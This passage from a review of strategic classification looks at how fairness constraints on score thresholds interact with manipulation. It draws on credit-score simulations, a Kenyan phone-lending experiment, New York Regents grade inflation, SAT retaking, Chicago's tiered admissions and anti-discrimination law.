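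Zhang and colleagues considered a lender that anticipates manipulation and compared the share of people who manipulate with and without each constraint, over a wide range of manipulation costs. Usually the constraint increased manipulation in one group and reduced it in the other. When the groups' costs differed a lot, the increase was in the group with lower costs. When costs were very high for everyone, demographic parity increased manipulation among both African Americans and Hispanics. For Caucasians and Asians, at some costs one constraint increased manipulation in a group while the other constraint reduced it in the same group.

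The sizes of the groups matter here too. The data contain about seven Caucasians for every African American. With these proportions and the main costs from before, a lender under equal opportunity adjusts mostly to Caucasians, so it accepts about 99 per cent of repayers in both groups. Manipulation rises from 10 to about 15 per cent of unqualified Caucasians and nearly disappears among African Americans, because their threshold is now very low. But the lender also accepts about two thirds of the African Americans who would default, and loses money on the group.

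### When improvement is easy

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh come closest to basing their model of behaviour on evidence. They collected reports of how much credit scores rise after genuine improvement, such as paying on time or taking out a credit-builder loan, and after manipulation, such as paying to be added to a stranger's well-run account. Improvement typically added 45 to 85 points and manipulation 7 to 45. Their simulation sets the cost of improvement at 0.3 of the value of acceptance and the cost of manipulation at 0.2, in every group.

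On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated boosts are 0.45 to 0.85 for an unqualified person who improves and 0.07 to 0.45 for anyone who manipulates. These are the reported point gains divided by 100, but FICO scores span 550 points, from 300 to 850. An improvement of 45 to 85 points is therefore about 8 to 15 per cent of the FICO range, while the simulated improvement is 45 to 85 per cent of the range. Also, everyone in the simulation who tries to improve becomes qualified.

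When improvement is this powerful, the anticipating lender's aims hardly conflict. In a population with four groups of equal size, nearly everybody ends up qualified and the lender accepts nearly everybody, so both fairness constraints hold with almost no change to the thresholds. African Americans improve more than Caucasians when both groups start with the same low base rate, because more unqualified African Americans have scores too far below the threshold to reach it through manipulation.

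A lender that ignores how people respond to its decision rule does worse. Even under equal opportunity, its true-positive rates diverge between groups once people respond. Under demographic parity, after people respond, it accepts about 60 per cent of qualified and 30 per cent of unqualified African Americans, but nearly all unqualified people in the other groups. Under either constraint, fewer African Americans end up qualified than if the same lender were unconstrained.

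Alhanouti and Naghizadeh reran the simulation with the cost of improvement set at 0.9 of the value of acceptance, so that nobody chose to improve. The anticipating lender could no longer rely on improvement to equalise rates. To meet either constraint, it had to lower the threshold for African Americans and substantially raise the one for Caucasians, which reduced its payoff and led more unqualified African Americans to manipulate.

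### What these calculations can establish

The credit data show that the theorems' conditions can occur together. In the fitted distributions, a higher score always makes repayment more likely, as the models require. Some of the four groups have base rates above one half and others below, and the group with the lowest base rate is also the disadvantaged one. If people behaved as Zhang and colleagues assume, a lender with these applicants could widen the gap between groups by deterring manipulation.

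But the data cannot show whether people behave that way. The published results for Caucasians and African Americans range from 0.028 to 0.871, even though they all use the same scores and the same starting gap. The differences come entirely from assumptions about costs, detection, improvement and the lender's preferences.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* points out that people can game some of the features behind a FICO score, such as the number of open bank accounts, so even the "original" scores, and the curves based on them, may already reflect earlier gaming. Choosing between the models would take a different kind of evidence, such as how many borrowers fake an application when a lender moves its threshold, and how many of the others succeed in improving their finances.

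## Evidence from people and from cut-offs in use

People change their behaviour when they learn that a score matters, though often less skilfully than the models assume. No study appears to have measured both manipulation and the gap between groups before and after a decision maker changed its thresholds, so the theorems remain untested outside calculations. The closest evidence comes from experiments with scoring rules, exams whose graders stopped inflating marks, and schools that already use separate cut-offs.

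### Paying people to change their scores

The most direct measurements of the cost of manipulation come from Kenya, where many lenders use phone records to decide who gets a loan. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built an app that imitates such a lender, and 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi agreed to install it. The app recorded how they used their phones and paid them each week based on that use.

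In some weeks the app paid for a single behaviour, chosen at random. Each US cent it offered per text message led to about 25 extra texts a week. Each cent it offered per weekend call to someone outside the person's contacts led to about 1.2 extra calls. In general, people found texts easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages and calls easier than incoming ones.

The cost of manipulation also differed between people. Those who reported good technical skills found manipulation about 10 per cent easier than the rest, while someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game the rule found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. Most of the variation was therefore within the two skill groups. The 2.5 figure is rough, because Björkegren and colleagues shrank their estimates of individual differences heavily to remove noise. They did not estimate costs separately by ethnicity,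 sex or income, as the theorems about groups would require. They also assumed that costs rise with the square of the change in behaviour, so the experiment does not test whether a fixed cost would describe some kinds of manipulation better.

In other weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, roughly $10, to anyone it classified as a high earner. The rule rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. People who knew only the goal made about 7 fewer calls than usual and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. People who could see the rule made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that people can game a rule with several parts, even when they can read it.

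Manipulation still made the predictions worse. Across three targets (income, intelligence and overall phone activity), publishing an ordinary rule increased its average error by 23 per cent, from $4.00 to $4.93 in weekly payments. Björkegren and colleagues also designed a rule that gives less weight to behaviours people can easily change. When published, it had an average error of $4.31, 8 per cent more than the ordinary rule had when kept secret. Each rule was the same for everyone and set a payment without using a threshold, and the comparison covers accuracy, not gaps between groups.

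Few institutions could run such an experiment before setting a threshold, but they may not have to. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers, local staff and American online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their predictions were too low on average but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

### Misreading the rule

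Research on strategic classification usually assumes that people respond optimally to a published rule. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested this assumption with 100 Americans. Participants imagined advising a relative whose college application an AI system would score. They divided ten hours of preparation between parts of the application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. A bar chart accurately showed how much each part counted.

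When the parts counted about equally, 21 of 27 people found a best plan with two parts, and 14 of 25 did with four. When the parts had clearly different weights, only 5 of 24 succeeded with two parts and 1 of 24 with four. People tended to spend too little time on the most important part, falling short by an average of 4.1 hours in the hardest version. In that version, 18 people also spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted.

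This finding is a bigger problem for models in which people change several features at once than for the impostor model. Someone who hires an impostor does not have to divide effort between features, only to judge how much the impostor would raise the chance of passing. The experiment did not test that judgement.

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a firm can do worse when applicants misjudge its decision rule, because qualified applicants may stop just short of the threshold while unqualified ones overshoot it. If one group understood the rule less well than another, its qualified members could lose places even if raising a score were equally hard for both groups, but the study did not compare groups.

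### Responding to a rule nobody has published

People also adjust to rules they have only guessed at. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies, with 13,342 participants, that compared people who expected an AI to assess them with people who expected a human to do so. Those who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive because they believed an AI would value analysis more.

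One of the studies had a baseline. People rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. Among people who were assessed both ways, at least four days apart, 27 per cent would have cleared a cut-off of 6 only when they expected the AI. Some of that difference must be ordinary variation between two sets of answers.

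The effect also appeared outside questionnaires. When 1,789 people ranked their strengths to qualify for a real research pool, those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked analytical strengths higher. On the freelancing site Upwork, 278 people applied for an event-planning job. Those assessed by an AI rated themselves 4.41 on average, compared with 4.02 for those assessed by a human recruiter, though Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee random assignment there.

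These people didn't know the threshold or what the assessor was looking for. In two further experiments, Goergen and colleagues asked participants to consider that an algorithm might be good at something other than what they expected, or might be able to judge emotion and intuition. The shift towards analytical answers disappeared in one experiment and reversed in the other. So beliefs about the rule can matter as much as the rule itself, which supports models such as Lv and colleagues', where people aim at a threshold that doesn't exist.

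Alhanouti and Naghizadeh rightly cite these results as an example of strategic behaviour, but the results provide little evidence about gaps between groups. In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to represent the US population, Goergen and colleagues tested whether the effect varied with more than a dozen characteristics, including sex, income and education. Only age made a significant difference, with a stronger effect among younger people, and one significant result among that many tests could easily be due to chance. Even if groups shift their answers equally, the gap in selection rates can change, because the shift affects selection only for people near the cut-off.

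### When graders stop inflating marks

New York's school-leaving exams, the Regents Examinations, come closest to a natural experiment on how manipulation affects gaps between groups. Students needed 55 or 65 points out of 100 to pass, depending on the diploma, and until 2012 teachers at their own schools marked the papers. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues used records of about 1.1 million New York City students to estimate how many scores teachers had inflated. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, then counted the missing scores just below each cut-off and the extra scores at or just above it.

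Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised about 44 per cent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short of passing, or 6 per cent of all scores. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80 per cent. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the papers, and manipulation disappeared. Neither reform changed the passing scores, so together they show what happens when a decision maker prevents manipulation directly instead of moving a threshold.

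Teachers inflated a larger share of Black and Hispanic students' scores than of other students', but only because more of those students were close to a cut-off. Among scores just below the line, teachers inflated 43 per cent in schools with many Black and Hispanic students and 45 per cent in schools with few. So manipulation was about equally easy to obtain in each group, but the disadvantaged group gained more from it. The same was true in the earlier example, where half of the unqualified people in each group hired impostors.

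An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. In an earlier version with the same title, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) estimated that the gap in graduation rates between Black and White students would be about 5 per cent (not 5 percentage points) larger without manipulation. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because the estimated effect of an inflated score on graduation was 27 per cent in that version and 21 per cent in the later one.

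Stanford Graduate School of Education's summary of the research calls this narrowing of the gap artificial, and it was when measured on original scores. But the diplomas were real, and students who would have missed out on them without inflated scores had something to lose from the reform. Others may have gained from it. Dee and colleagues find that an inflated score made a student about 10 percentage points less likely to take the exams for a more advanced diploma, apparently because students who scraped through had not learned the basics.

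Dee and colleagues report a similar result from Romania. When the authorities put cameras in the rooms used for the school-leaving exam, cheating fell, but so did poor students' access to college.

Both cases bear on the suggestion that catching more cheats could resolve the conflict between the two aims. In the example based on Xie and colleagues' model, better detection narrowed the gap because it led the college to set more lenient thresholds for the disadvantaged group and encouraged people to study. New York and Romania improved enforcement without any such change in the cut-off, and disadvantaged students lost the most. The outcomes in these two cases also counted people who had passed by manipulation, whom the measure in Xie and colleagues' model leaves out.

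### Who takes the test again

Retaking the SAT mostly helps the advantaged group, whereas manipulation in New York helped the disadvantaged one. The rules allow retaking, and students may learn something between attempts, so it is not cheating. But it resembles manipulation in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, because a student pays a fee and makes some effort for an uncertain increase in a known score. About three quarters of the four-year colleges that use the SAT say they count only a student's best result, so another attempt can only help at those colleges.

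In *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, Goodman, Gurantz and Smith examined the records of nearly 14 million students who finished high school between 2006 and 2014. Just over half retook the SAT. Students from families with incomes below $50,000 were 21 percentage points less likely to retake it than students from high-income families, and Black, Hispanic and Native American students were 9 points less likely than White students. Each attempt cost roughly $40 to $60, but poor students could have the fee waived for the first two.

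Students who retake may be more ambitious than those who don't, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit of retaking. Goodman and colleagues instead compare students who score just below a multiple of 100, such as 1,490, with those who just reach it. The two groups have almost the same ability, but those just below are slightly more likely to retake. The comparison therefore gives the effect of retaking on students who retake because they narrowly missed a round number.

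Retaking the SAT once raised the score that colleges use by about 90 points out of 2,400 and made students 13 percentage points more likely to enrol at a four-year college. For low-income students, enrolment rose by about 30 percentage points. Multiplying that effect by the 21-point difference in retaking rates gives about 6 percentage points, or a quarter of the enrolment gap between low-income and high-income students who take the SAT. Among all high school graduates, about half of whom never take an entrance exam, unequal retaking explains up to 10 per cent of the income gap in enrolment and up to 7 per cent of the racial gap.

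This supports Hu and colleagues' assumption that members of the advantaged group can raise their scores more easily, or at least that they do so more often. It fits less well with the idea that people respond to the decision maker's threshold. Students aim for the round numbers because of their first digit, even where no college has its cut-off there.

The estimates may also overstate what would happen if everyone retook the test. Students who try again after a near miss may be unusually keen to get into college, as Goodman and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that colleges' behaviour would not change. A college with limited places would have to raise its cut-off if many more applicants had higher scores, which would remove some of the benefit, as happened in Hu and colleagues' example of subsidised test preparation.

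### Separate cut-offs in Chicago

Chicago's selective high schools use group-specific thresholds, although the city adopted them for diversity and not to discourage manipulation. From 1980 to 2009, the schools used racial quotas. Since 2010, the city has sorted about 800 small census areas into four tiers, using six measures, including family income, adult education and home ownership. Each school fills 30 per cent of its places with the highest scorers from anywhere and reserves 17.5 per cent for each tier. The score combines an entrance exam, an earlier state test and school grades.

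Each tier's cut-off is the score of the last student to get one of its reserved places, so tiers with fewer high scorers have lower cut-offs. The district doesn't choose the cut-offs directly. For the reserved places, the result is close to demographic parity between neighbourhoods, except that the number of places is limited, which it isn't in the theoretical models.

Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, used 16,818 students' applications for 2013–14 to work out who would have got into the two most selective schools under other rules. The table compares the tiers with two simulated alternatives.

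| School and measure | One cut-off for all | Neighbourhood tiers | Racial quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payton: Black or Hispanic | 21% | 37% | 52% |
| Payton: eligible for free or reduced-price lunch | 15% | 25% | 26% |
| Payton: average score | 99.1 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Northside: Black or Hispanic | 19% | 35% | 28% |
| Northside: eligible for free or reduced-price lunch | 23% | 34% | 24% |
| Northside: average score | 99.0 | 97.8 | 98.9 |

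Separate cut-offs increase the share of disadvantaged students, as the district designed them to do. But neighbourhood is an imprecise substitute for race or income. Under the tiers, the district turns away some high-scoring minority students from better-off areas and admits some much lower scorers from poor ones. Ellison and Pathak calculate that a plan using race directly could have achieved the same racial diversity with about a quarter of the reduction in average scores.

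Chicago sets lower cut-offs for disadvantaged students, whereas in Theorem 5.4 a decision maker who wants to deter impostors makes the disadvantaged group's threshold stricter. The Chicago figures compare admissions rules while holding students' scores fixed, so they cannot show whether the lower cut-offs led to more or less cheating on the exam.

### Lying about one's group

Separate thresholds give people who face the stricter one a new reason to lie about which group they belong to, so that they qualify under the more lenient one. The main models rule out such lies. Estornell and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody can lie about group membership, and Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume that the firm observes it.

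The reward for such a lie can be much larger than the reward for hiring an impostor. In the running example, with base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, a decision maker who anticipates impostors sets thresholds of −0.68 for Group A and 2.01 for Group B. An honest, unqualified member of B then has a 0.02 probability of passing. Hiring an impostor would raise that probability by 0.13, but claiming to belong to A would raise it by 0.73. The same claim would raise a qualified member's probability by 0.80.

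Under the thresholds that ignore manipulation, either kind of applicant would gain 0.55 by claiming to belong to Group A. Moving the thresholds apart to discourage impostors therefore increases the temptation to lie about one's group. If such lies had no downside, everybody would claim to be in Group A, and a decision maker facing equally large groups would return to the single threshold that equal opportunity produced, with a selection-rate gap of 0.15 instead of 0.83.

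How far people would go depends on what defines the group and how carefully the decision maker checks. There is good evidence that people misreport their means when benefits depend on them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey, to seem less wealthy. They also cite a case in Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for social programmes. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

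In Chicago, families in better-off areas may be tempted to claim an address in a poorer one. Ellison and Pathak find that moving house to gain admission seems to be "quite rare". But families can use a relative's address without moving, so this doesn't show that false addresses are rare. The district chose not to use data on individual families, partly because it doubted that the data would stay reliable once school places depended on it. A family can falsify its own income much more easily than its area's average income, which is an advantage of neighbourhood tiers that the comparison of average scores leaves out.

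### What the law allows

American law forbids most of the policies in the theorems when the groups are races or sexes. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer may therefore neither raise a group's threshold to deter impostors nor lower it to equalise selection rates. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on the same grounds and several others, so a lender could not lawfully set the thresholds of 11 for Caucasians and 34 for African Americans from the credit-score calculations.

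The rules on using race to admit or assign students tightened in stages. As Ellison and Pathak recount, the Supreme Court held in 2003 that public institutions could use race in admissions only for a compelling purpose that they could not achieve without it, and in 2007 it struck down race-based school assignment in Seattle and Jefferson County, Kentucky. In 2023 it ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

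The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits direct discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in employment, education and the supply of goods and services. It lets member states adopt "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages linked to either. That might allow some lowering of a disadvantaged group's threshold, but it does not justify raising one to deter fraud. The EU's AI Act classes systems that select job applicants, decide school admissions or score people's credit as high-risk and imposes extra duties on them, but it does not lift the ban on discrimination.

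Several of the theoretical remedies therefore cannot be used for race in the United States. The separate preference weights that Xie and colleagues propose would produce separate thresholds, as would most ways of equalising selection rates, true-positive rates or the burden of manipulation. Setting different stakes for different groups, as in Penn and Patty, would conflict with the same laws if the groups were races or sexes.

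Thresholds based on neighbourhood or income are more likely to survive a legal challenge than thresholds based on race, because they don't classify anyone by race. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a Boston plan that had allocated places at selective schools by postcode, which left a lower court's ruling for the city in place. These thresholds can close gaps between neighbourhoods and some of the gap between races, though Chicago's experience suggests that they are an inefficient way to reduce the racial gap.

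A decision maker can also apply one rule to everybody and use group membership only while designing it, as Estornell and colleagues do. Such a rule risks fairness reversal if it is stricter than the ordinary one. Giving less weight to features that people can easily fake, as Björkegren and colleagues did, requires no information about anyone's group. Marking exams centrally or checking applicants' documents doesn't require it either, provided that the checks don't single out one group.

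A decision maker that adopts one of these remedies would still need to know applicants' groups to measure the remedy's effect on the gap. US credit rules generally stop lenders from asking about race, with exceptions such as mortgages, so many lenders would have to estimate race from names and addresses to tell whether a measure against fraud had widened the gap.
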